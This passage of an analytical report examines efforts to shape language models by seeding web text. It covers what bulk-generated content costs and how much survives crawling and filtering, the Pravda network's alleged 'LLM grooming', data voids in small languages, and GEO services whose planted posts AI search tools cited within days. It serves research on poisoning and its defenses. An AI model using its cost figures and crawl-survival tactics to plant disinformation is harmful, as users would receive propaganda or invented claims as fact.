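If a developer kept only the rewritten pages, the 0.13% inclusion probability for comments would fall to about 0.085% for a claim. However, the training mixtures for Soofi S and the Nemotron models also include the original pages, with any triggers on them. The test covered one prompt and one rewriting model. A prompt that asks for a few questions about a page would probably drop more of what a commenter added at the bottom.

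Honest writing should fare much the same. A rewriter would probably turn the family anecdote about honey into something close to the explainer, keeping the glucose crystals and the warm water but dropping Dad and the toast.

The main phase of Soofi S's training includes three passes over high-grade originals. One Nemotron-CC release also has about two tokens of rewritten text for every high-grade original token, and training includes two passes over the rewrites. If the rewrites are spread evenly across the originals and 65% of them keep a given claim, the model trains on the claim roughly 3 + 2 × 2 × 0.65 = 5.6 times, but on the author's own sentence only three times.

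Models may learn the claim well from the additional versions, as they did from the paraphrased biographies in *Hubble*. But these versions don't help an essayist who wants future models to pick up a distinctive style, which depends on the original page getting a high enough grade to stay in the mixture.

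## Bulk publishing with generated text

Anyone who wants to fill a website can use the same models that developers use to rewrite web pages. Before these models existed, publishing a huge number of articles mostly meant paying writers, which was expensive, or copying other people's work, which duplicate removal catches. Generated text is cheap, and a model can word each article differently.

### What a million articles cost

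An 800-word article is about 1,070 tokens, so a million of them total roughly 1.07 billion. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. The table uses the prices OpenAI listed in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is its flagship, and GPT-6 Luna is a small model for simple, low-cost work.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | A million 800-word articles |
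|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $42,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $10,700 |
| GPT-6 Luna, standard rate | $0.50 | $530 |
| GPT-6 Luna, discounted rate | $0.25 | $270 |

Instructions add little to this cost. OpenAI charges Luna's users $0.10 per million input tokens, so a 200-token prompt for each of the million articles would cost $20 in total. A model that reasons at length before writing would cost more. A million articles from freelance writers at an assumed $50 each would cost $50 million, more than 90,000 times as much as generating them with Luna at its standard price.

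Prices have also fallen quickly. According to the timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), OpenAI introduced an earlier Luna model in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 at the end of July. Generating the same million articles would have cost $6,400 in June and $1,280 in August.

### How many of them reach a corpus

Suppose someone spreads the million articles over 100 new domains, and Common Crawl visits all of them every month for a year. In August 2026 it took an average of 65 pages per domain, but obscure domains usually get fewer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 71 Common Crawl snapshots and found a median of 9 to 28 pages per domain in the two least-linked groups, which together contain 99% of domains. The table estimates how many articles would be crawled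 and pass the filters at 65 pages per domain and at 9. It uses the share of English pages that passed Olmo 3's rules and language filter, and the share that passed its quality classifier in the comment study.

| Stage | 65 pages per domain | 9 pages per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Captured in twelve crawls | 78,000 | 10,800 |
| Past the rules and language filter (38%) | 29,600 | 4,100 |
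| Past the quality classifier (47%) | 14,000 | 1,900 |

Most of the loss happens at the crawl. Both columns are high estimates, because they assume that every domain gets into every crawl and that the crawler never takes the same page twice. But obscure sites often have few pages to begin with, so the crawler might take more from a very large one. Fluent articles in ordinary paragraphs would probably also pass the filters more often than the average page. Even if every crawled article passed, at least 92% of the million would never enter the corpus by this route.

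Duplicate removal matters if the articles resemble one another. If the million articles were light edits of 1,000 originals, a developer who removed near-duplicates across all snapshots would keep about 1,000 at most, and the quality classifier would cut that to around 470. Duplicate removal would take out almost none of a million separately written articles.

Generating the captured articles would have cost between $6 and $42 at Luna's standard price. A seeder who relies on Common Crawl is therefore now limited by a shortage of links from central sites rather than of text, and cheaper models don't provide those links. Other crawlers may go deeper into a large site, but the companies that run them don't publish their limits.

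### Content farms

Most people who publish generated text in bulk are probably after advertising money and have no interest in training data. An AI content farm is a site that posts large amounts of generated text as though people had written it. NewsGuard (2026), which sells lists of such sites to advertisers, describes farms with bland names such as Times Business News that post dozens of articles a day. According to NewsGuard, automated exchanges will keep placing a brand's advertisements on these farms unless the brand takes steps to exclude untrustworthy sites. Generating 50 articles a day with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $10 a year, so advertising revenue from a small number of visitors could cover it.

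Accuracy hardly affects a content farm's advertising income. In October 2025 a farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of Bad Bunny for the halftime show. Coca-Cola did not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies.

Some operators take over real publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media had been buying struggling news sites and filling them with generated articles. The company halted publication in September 2026 after their investigation for the magazine Futurism. Other sites already link to a working news site, so text published there would be much more likely to be crawled than text on a new domain.

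NewsGuard finds content farms by using detection software from Pangram Labs to look for sites with a substantial amount of generated text, and its analysts then check the results. A site qualifies if it doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI and if an average reader would assume that people wrote it. NewsGuard had counted 3,006 sites in March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard linked 358 of the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

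The true number must be much higher. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a count of more than 15,000 in French alone. The two counts may define a farm differently, but a fivefold gap for a single language suggests that NewsGuard's tally mainly reflects how many sites it has checked.

### The generated share of the web

Content farms produce only part of the generated text online, since ordinary businesses also use chatbots to write their pages. Estimates of the total share range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers count different things.

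The marketing firm Graphite found in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new articles were written mainly by AI, a share that has been flat since early 2025. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English pages of all ages from Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive and corrected their estimate for detector errors.

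| Study | Pages counted | Generated share | Detector and its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite's earlier study | Articles and listicles published up to May 2025 | About 50% | Surfer flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of generated ones |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 snapshot | 10% | Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | The same |
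| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Open Pangram missed 28% of generated English text in one test; Binoculars, a second detector, also scored the English pages |

The error rates for Surfer come from Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). They are probably too low, because Graphite measured how often Surfer missed generated articles by testing it on articles Graphite had generated itself with one model, GPT-4o. Graphite's later study used three other detectors and reached much the same result. All these studies use "generated" loosely. Graphite counts an article if most of its text appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), and the other two studies include human writing that a model edited.

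The share of generated text in Common Crawl can keep rising while Graphite's share for new articles stays flat, because a snapshot contains many pages from before 2022. If half of new articles are generated, the total share will keep climbing towards half as new pages accumulate. Visokay and colleagues found that the total share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The 35% figure for recent pages is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random sample.

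The gap between the two Common Crawl studies is harder to explain. For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, more than three times the Pew figure, although both teams used Open Pangram. Part of the difference is that Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for misses. The two are related by

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

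If a detector flags 10% of pages, catches 72% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share is 0.09/0.71, or about 13%. Most of the gap between the two estimates remains after this correction. The most likely cause is the text each team fed to the detector. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which include menus and other clutter that could hide the signs of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues used text extracted by Trafilatura and excluded pages where it came to fewer than 500 characters. They also set the detector's threshold differently. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same pages, so a range of 13% to 33% for English is safer than either figure.

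The 17% estimate for pages with no English is even weaker. Open Pangram detected only 36% of generated text in a test of languages other than English, and that test used text from 2023-era models.

Generated text is most common on the sites that crawlers give the lowest priority. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and estimated that 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group contained generated text, compared with 11.6% in the most central group. They found a share of about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites. Common Crawl favors well-linked domains, so it keeps some generated text out of its archive, but a lot evidently still gets in.

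### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, the best-known case of bulk publishing aimed at language models, relies mainly on copying. It republishes posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and produces nothing original, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). By November 2026, CheckFirst had counted more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. GPT-6 Luna could write that many 800-word articles for about $8,000 at its standard price.

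VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. The agency linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the network kept publishing.

The idea that the pro-Russia network's real audience is AI comes mainly from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. The Project examined 108 new domains and subdomains of largely identical, automated pages, and estimated that the network publishes at least 3 million articles a year. It concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models with pro-Kremlin content". It called this tactic LLM grooming, meaning mass publication intended to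 shape what language models say.

The claim that the network targets language models is an inference from its behaviour. Producing millions of articles that few people read makes little sense as ordinary propaganda, and more sense if the articles are meant for machines. But those machines could be search engines, or a contractor might be inflating its output to impress whoever pays for it. DFRLab later judged, more confidently than the Project, that the network is "almost certainly" aimed at language models, but its audit adds little evidence about the operators' intentions. The network's sites provide sitemaps for crawlers, but so do many ordinary sites, to help their pages appear in search results.

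Reports that chatbots repeat Pravda's claims, including the NewsGuard figure of 33% of responses that Meduza passed on, mostly concern retrieval.

#### Pravda in Common Crawl

For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab looked up the network's English-language site, news-pravda.com, in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the sitemap and partly to a rise in the domain's value to the crawler. The two explanations are related, since Common Crawl takes addresses from sitemaps only for domains it considers important. Other sites must have linked to the domain for it to be considered important. The linking sites aren't identified in the audit, but links from the network's critics would raise the domain's score as much as links from its supporters.

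Even so, the number of pages listed in the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive, as one would expect if the crawl budget limits what a bulk publisher can gain.

DFRLab's prediction that this material will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy is too confident. If all 40,000 pages were in one snapshot, they would be about one page in 55,000, and they would still have to pass the later stages. At the average rates for English pages, about 15,000 would pass Olmo 3's rules and about 7,000 of those would pass its quality classifier, not counting any losses to duplicate removal.

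Those losses could be heavy, because the network copies text that other sites also carry. If RT and several Pravda sites have the same English article, MinHash would usually group the copies together, and many developers would keep just one. That copy might be Pravda's, but the corpus would still contain the article only once, as it might have without the network. MinHash would not match versions in different languages. A developer can also block all 88 sites by address, but that would leave the state media and official sites that the network copies.

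#### Pravda in a curated corpus

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi examined whether such pages survive filtering. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that he associated with the network, and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. He then searched a Nemotron dataset from NVIDIA. Its high-quality part contained 21,998 documents from these domains, or 30 per million, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part.

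These figures almost certainly overstate the network's presence. Brandizzi started from web addresses containing "pravda", which means "truth" in several Slavic languages and appears in the names of many unrelated newspapers. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both Ukraine and Slovakia have a well-known news outlet with Pravda in its name. Thousands of the documents date from 2013, a decade before the English Pravda site began to grow. If many of the documents are ordinary journalism, that would also explain why the high-quality part of the dataset had more of them.

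Brandizzi acknowledges that only about 2.68% of the documents he found were hard propaganda. The high-quality part would contain around 590 such documents if the same share held there. He also left out English because he lacked the computing power to include it, so his search can't show what happened to the pages that DFRLab counted.

#### What Llama could reproduce

When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the openings of particular texts, the results differed sharply between operations.

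| Text | What Common Crawl held | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT article, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Nearly the whole article |
| Press release from the Chinese state channel CGTN, March 2023 | Press releases of this kind, with their text | Nearly the whole release |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without the articles | Nothing |
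| English Pravda pages | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, as most are too recent |

The RT article repeated a false Kremlin story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. DFRLab thinks Llama could recite it because Common Crawl had captured it 17 times. That is plausible, since a much smaller model in the *Hubble* experiments began to recite Wikipedia passages at 16 copies. But other sites may have reprinted the article, and Meta has its own crawler, so Llama's training data could have contained more or fewer than 17 copies.

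Reliable Russian News belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. DFRLab infers from the failed test that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". The inference is weak because Llama may have trained on the articles without being able to reproduce them. That would be likely if the crawler captured each article only once or twice, but the audit gives only the total number of archived pages.

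Glassbridge's failure is much easier to explain, since its sites load their articles with JavaScript. The same domains host paid press releases, which are in the HTML that the server sends. The CGTN release, which promoted *The Legacy of War*, a documentary about the Iraq War, shows that such publicity can end up in a model's weights. Nothing suggests that its writers had language models in mind.

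DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result partly supports this, since a large model evidently learned a piece of state propaganda well enough to recite it. But the result is not evidence that bulk publishing works, because RT is a major broadcaster that publishes for human readers, and developers who train on news from the open web will pick up its articles unless they block it.

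The evidence shows that Pravda network articles reached the archive, but it doesn't show that they were used to train a model. Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab cautions that Meta filters its data and that archiving doesn't guarantee training. DFRLab chose Llama because few models of that size are available without chatbot fine-tuning. A comparable model trained on text from 2025 or later would allow a direct test, but the test could still miss articles that influenced the opinions in the model's output without leaving any sentence it could reproduce.

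## Little-covered languages and topics

The Pravda network's pages on the war in Ukraine are mixed with a huge amount of other text on the subject. The same number of pages would make up a much larger share of the training text on a little-covered subject or in a language with few web pages. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for search queries that turn up little or nothing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how people with political or commercial aims exploit these gaps. In training text, a data void is a topic or language with so little reliable text that a small amount of new text can dominate it.

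### The arithmetic

If b documents on a topic exist and a seeder adds s more, then

seeded share = s / (s + b)

Fifty seeded documents make up half of the documents on a topic that previously had 50. They make up about 0.01% on a topic that previously had 500,000, and the seeder would need to publish another 499,950 to reach half.

Only documents that reach the corpus count toward the seeded share. If half of the 50 original documents are on news sites that block AI crawlers, and crawlers capture all 50 seeded ones, the seeded share is 50/75, or 67%.

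A seeder can also create a data void by inventing a term, because if nobody else has written about it, even a small amount of seeded text makes up all the coverage. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who built up web content around new terms to attract searchers. When researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania, their four documents were at first the only text about it.

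A large share of the text on a topic doesn't guarantee an effect on a model, though. If only four documents on a topic exist, they may still be too few for a model to learn anything from.

### How much text each language has

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists Common Crawl shares for 30 languages. The table applies four of these shares to a snapshot of 2.16 billion pages, the size of the October 2026 crawl, and shows what share 1,000 additional pages would make up.

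| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Pages in the snapshot | Share of 1,000 added pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 887 million | 0.0001% |
| Finnish | 0.37% | 8 million | 0.01% |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 1.1 million | 0.09% |
| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 0.0001% | About 2,200 | 32% |

The number of speakers poorly predicts the amount of text. Arabic has about 370 million speakers and 0.65% of the pages, while Finnish has 5.5 million speakers and more than half as many pages as Arabic. Russian is not on the list, but *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it accounts for 6.5% of Common Crawl's pages, more than any other language except English.

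The shares for the smallest languages are rough. Common Crawl labels pages with software that recognises only 160 languages, so it can't count pages in any others. Since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for addresses of pages in languages other than English. By the time Common Crawl reported on the project, 67 people had added over 4,700 addresses, and it was looking for native speakers to check them.

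FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, contains about 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of these have at least 10,000 documents, and more than 600 have 100 or fewer. The large languages take up most of the space. *TokEval* (2026) reports that among 30 of FineWeb2's languages, Russian accounts for 32.9% of the bytes and Chinese for 11.8%. The byte count somewhat overstates Russian's share of the text, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one.

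Publishing much of the text in a small language may have less effect than expected, because developers may train on very little of that language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the mix of languages in open-weight models' training data by having each model generate 100,000 pieces of text and counting the languages. The output was heavily weighted toward English. A model can also use some of what it learned in English when it answers in another language, so a false claim in Nepali may still compete with English text on the same subject.

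### Why curation works less well in small languages

Language identification causes much of the trouble, because even at a low error rate, mislabelled pages from a large language can outnumber the pages in a small one. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in a small language and 10 million in a large, closely related one. A program that recognises 95% of the small language's pages and mislabels 0.1% of the large language's pages as the small one would collect 950 correct pages and 10,000 wrong ones. About 91% of the corpus would be in the wrong language. *FineWeb2* reports contamination of over 90% in some small-language corpora.

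For each language, FineWeb2's developers listed words that are common in that language and rare in others. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words, and the developers dropped those documents unless the web address pointed to the language. This filter helped, but a word list can't separate a careful article from a bad translation that uses the same words.

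Language identifiers perform worse on web pages than their published accuracy figures imply. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than 80 volunteers, mostly native speakers, labeled lines from real web pages in 109 language varieties. The researchers scored eight identifiers with F1, which is 100 for a perfect program and falls when it misses text in a language or assigns other text to it. GlotLID, the identifier used for FineWeb2, scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean translations and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. Real performance is probably worse, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find the pages and so couldn't include any that all of them missed.

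Language identifiers are also biased towards religious text. For many small languages, the only clean text available to train an identifier is a Bible translation, so it finds more pages that read like the Bible and misses ordinary ones. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Identifiers only partly explain this, since some languages have little else online.

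The later filters depend on the same few sources. FineWeb2's developers set many of their thresholds for each language from its Wikipedia, or from GlotLID's training text if the language had no Wikipedia. Some of these sources, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the "common words" the software extracted were English. The developers had to correct for this because a filter built on such a list would favour pages containing English.

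Removing duplicates requires splitting text into words, which is harder in languages that don't put spaces between them. Where no word splitter existed, FineWeb2's developers used one from a related language. A bad split could change the five-word sequences that MinHash compares, but there is no direct evidence that this leaves more copies in the dataset. The benefit of removing duplicates varied across the nine languages they tested, with no clear link to how much text each language had.

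Having a language model judge the pages would not yet solve the problem. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models on sentences that linguists had written to cover difficult grammar in each language. The best model's judgments had a correlation of 0.36 with the right answers (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the models tended to accept bad sentences. The linguists had picked the hardest items, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary mistakes.

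### Machine-translated Wikipedias

If a small language's corpus is mostly Wikipedia, the quality of the corpus depends largely on the quality of that Wikipedia edition. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that people had filled several small editions with machine translations into languages they didn't speak. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteer who took over the Greenlandic edition found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it.

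The African figures are only estimates by people who work on the sites, but they suggest a feedback loop. Translation software trained on a small Wikipedia makes mistakes, its output goes into new articles, and the next version is trained on those articles. Most of the people who post these translations probably mean to help the language. Though they are not seeders in the usual sense, they may influence how models write in Greenlandic more than any propaganda campaign does. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the dumps of many smaller editions are also easier to poison with timed edits than the English one.

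### The dispute over Russian disinformation

The best-known argument about data voids concerns chatbots that repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test that April and found a rate of 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
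|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims | 13 questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard's |
| Wording | A neutral question, a leading question and a request to write propaganda for each claim | One yes-or-no question for each claim |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Full list of questions published | No | Yes |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunkings separately, and they made up 48% of answers. Without its full questions and scoring rules, outsiders can't check how it sorted the borderline cases.

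The easier questions in the second test explain at most part of the gap. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 answered the five questions adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would be 21 out of 160, or 13%. The rest of the difference must come from the wording, the choice of chatbots and claims, the scoring and the date. The date could matter because the second test took place a month after NewsGuard's report. By then the companies had had time to block the sites, and the coverage had put debunkings of the claims online.

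Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to data voids. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), all to narrow questions. Fourteen of these were answers to the NewsGuard questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. The other 20 were answers to questions about obscure claims that only Pravda sites carried, such as US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. None of the 96 answers to three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited a Pravda site.

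This is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter, but it doesn't rule out grooming, which should work best where there is little other text. The researchers reply that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material of every kind and don't seem to target neglected topics. That is probably right, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without targeting them.

Data voids also can't account for all the false answers. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The other 17 could have come from other websites or from training, or the chatbots could have made them up. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately.

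GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a later test that used only topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). When GDI asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as fact.

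GDI, a nonprofit that assesses disinformation risk, also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites had appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers, and after the block they appeared in one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim still hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to show much, but blocking the source of a claim evidently doesn't supply the missing coverage.

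### Latvia's election

Those tests asked about claims that Russia was already promoting. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers to election questions from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, collected during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers.

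Who writes the text in a language seems to matter more than how much of it there is. Russian state media publish a great deal of professional news in Russian but hardly dominate news in Latvian, so a search in Russian is much more likely to return them. In the formula, s is large for Russian even though b is large too. If data voids alone explained the pattern, the hostile sources would appear more often in Latvian, which has far less text online than Russian. They would also appear less often on well-documented topics, but they appeared most often there.

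Covert seeding played a small part. The Pravda network supplied 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations did not increase before the vote, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that the main cause is how the assistants choose sources, rather than coordinated interference. The lack of an increase is evidence against a campaign timed to the election, but it is also consistent with a steady effort over many years. The Russian figure was 20.9% during Sweden's 2026 election, so the pattern isn't unique to Latvia, though Latvia's Russian-language media seem to strengthen it.

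The answers were generally factual, so 34.6% measures exposure and can't be compared with NewsGuard's 33%. The more practical problem is that the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state. Chatbots also cite state sources when asked questions in larger languages. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Questions slanted in Russia's favour drew more of these citations.

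### What a test of training would need

NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly observed retrieval, so none of them can show whether seeded text changed a model's weights.

Switching off search would remove live results, but it would not show where a false answer came from. To show that, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, adding the seeded pages to only one corpus. FineWeb2's developers compared their filters this way, using pairs of identical models with 1.46 billion weights. They trained each model on a single language, but a test of seeding would need to mix English with other languages to find out whether text in a large language makes up for a lack of text in a small one.

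The seeded pages could state harmless invented facts, so that no other source could supply the answers. Researchers could add these pages to a stored crawl, as Graf and colleagues did with comments, and run the whole crawl through a curation pipeline before training. They would have to vary both s and b, because a result for one ratio might reflect the number of seeded pages rather than their share. Native speakers would then need to grade the model's answers in the small language, alongside its answers to the same questions in English. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

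## Commercial and political efforts to shape AI answers

Companies and governments already pay to influence AI answers. Most of the evidence that this works concerns retrieval, where a new page can appear in an answer within days.

### What GEO sellers offer

Generative engine optimization (GEO) adapts search engine optimization to chatbots that search the web. Practitioners add statistics, quotations and references, write headings as questions, and answer each question directly below its heading. A bootmaker might replace "Our boots last for years" with "How long do the boots last? In a 2025 test, 87 of 100 pairs were still waterproof after 800 km", and link to the test. This helps readers if the test is real, but an invented test would probably work on a chatbot too.

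*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 companies that advertise services for shaping AI answers, five for the English-language market and eight for the Chinese. Entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most track what chatbots write about a client, and also produce or rewrite the client's content. A few also post that content on other people's platforms.

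The most public demonstration was in China. *GEOHunter* (2026) reports that the country's national consumer-rights broadcast showed in March 2026 how a generative engine optimization (GEO) service got major AI assistants, within days, to recommend a nonexistent product as the best in its category.

### The 40% figure

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). They built a benchmark of questions, each with a fixed set of web pages that could answer it. They rewrote one page in a set, gave the whole set to a language model, and measured how much of the model's answer cited the rewritten page.

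*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) explains the benchmark's measures. The simplest is the share of an answer's words that are in sentences citing the page. Another gives more weight to sentences near the beginning of the answer, where readers pay most attention, and a third combines the two. If sentences citing a page contain 30 of an answer's 150 words, the page's share is 20%. If rewriting the page raises the count to 42, its share rises to 28%, a relative gain of 40%.

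Aggarwal and colleagues reported gains of up to 40%, with citations, quotations and statistics among the most effective additions. Sellers who promise 40% are quoting the best result on one measure in one set-up. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the figure as a general claim and finds that general advice transfers poorly to new settings. A page's relevance to the question and its position in the model's input often matter more than the rewriting. Gains can also shrink when competitors optimise too.

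A bigger limitation is that the experiment gave the model the page, so it doesn't show whether a search would have found that page. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most GEO research still uses a fixed set of pages to separate the effect of the wording from changes in the search results. Rewriting a page to suit the model can make it harder to retrieve, according to the critical survey. Researchers have started to test the whole process. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the live web and records how real AI search tools rank them.

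### A made-up concept, cited within a week

Liu and colleagues also tested the whole process. They put 120 questions to ten AI search tools, four serving mainly the English-language web and six serving mainly the Chinese-language web, and recorded which sites each tool cited. In April 2026 they used ordinary accounts to post articles on nine public platforms that the tools often cited. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject people already discussed. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers that had not appeared in the tools' earlier answers. They then questioned all ten tools every day for a week, and later repeated the test with ten more invented topics.

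| Planted topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | About 39% | About 20% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | About 9% | About 1% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | About 5% | About 1% |
| Ten more invented topics, on average | 4.9 of 10 | 32% | 29% |

(The percentages in the first three rows assume that the 1,004 answers were divided evenly among the three topics.)

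In the second experiment, nine of the ten invented topics got into the answers of at least three tools, so the concept's success in the first experiment was not a fluke. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, leaves out this result. He wrote that four English-web tools cited the concept and that the other topics "mostly didn't land", which is true of those four tools in the first experiment, where only Perplexity cited the opinion articles and none cited the product.

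Invented topics are data voids, so the planted posts had almost no competition. But the questions about the invented product asked for comparisons and buying advice, which brings in real products. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the cause because the topics differed in several ways at once. Still, a company in a crowded market would probably see results closer to the table's second and third rows than to its first.

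A tool can also cite a text without using it. After the Chinese tool Yuanbao first cited the concept, it cited it again in all five of its remaining answers but repeated none of the planted details.

The choice of site strongly affected the results. In five matched comparisons, the article on a frequently cited platform always appeared in answers before the matching article on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts before any sign of the text appeared. A self-hosted WordPress site had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts. An essayist with a personal website will therefore probably not see results as quickly as the headline result suggests.

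The researchers deleted all their articles on the eleventh day, but some tools were still citing them when the test ended four days later.

They also paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an invented research topic. The seller published 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its planted details. A single purchase isn't enough to estimate the industry's success rate.

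### Retrieval now, training later

Liu and colleagues did not study training, which takes far longer than a week. A GEO client may hope to influence a chatbot's answers through both retrieval and training, but can verify only retrieval, when the chatbot links to the client's page. If a chatbot names the client with search switched off, it may have learned the name from the seller's posts, from news reports or from ten years of customer reviews, and there is no link to identify the source.

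Different kinds of publishing can work better for search than for training. Posting similar versions of an article on five platforms gives a search tool five chances to find it, but duplicate removal may leave only one of them in the training text.

### Common Crawl rank and AI mentions

Some marketers claim that a site's rank in Common Crawl affects how often AI systems mention it. Yesilyurt (2026), in *The Hidden Authority Signal*, introduced a free tool for looking up a site's rank by harmonic centrality, the link score that sets crawl priority. These marketers argue that the crawler visits high-ranking sites more often, so those sites make up more of the training data and models learn more about them.

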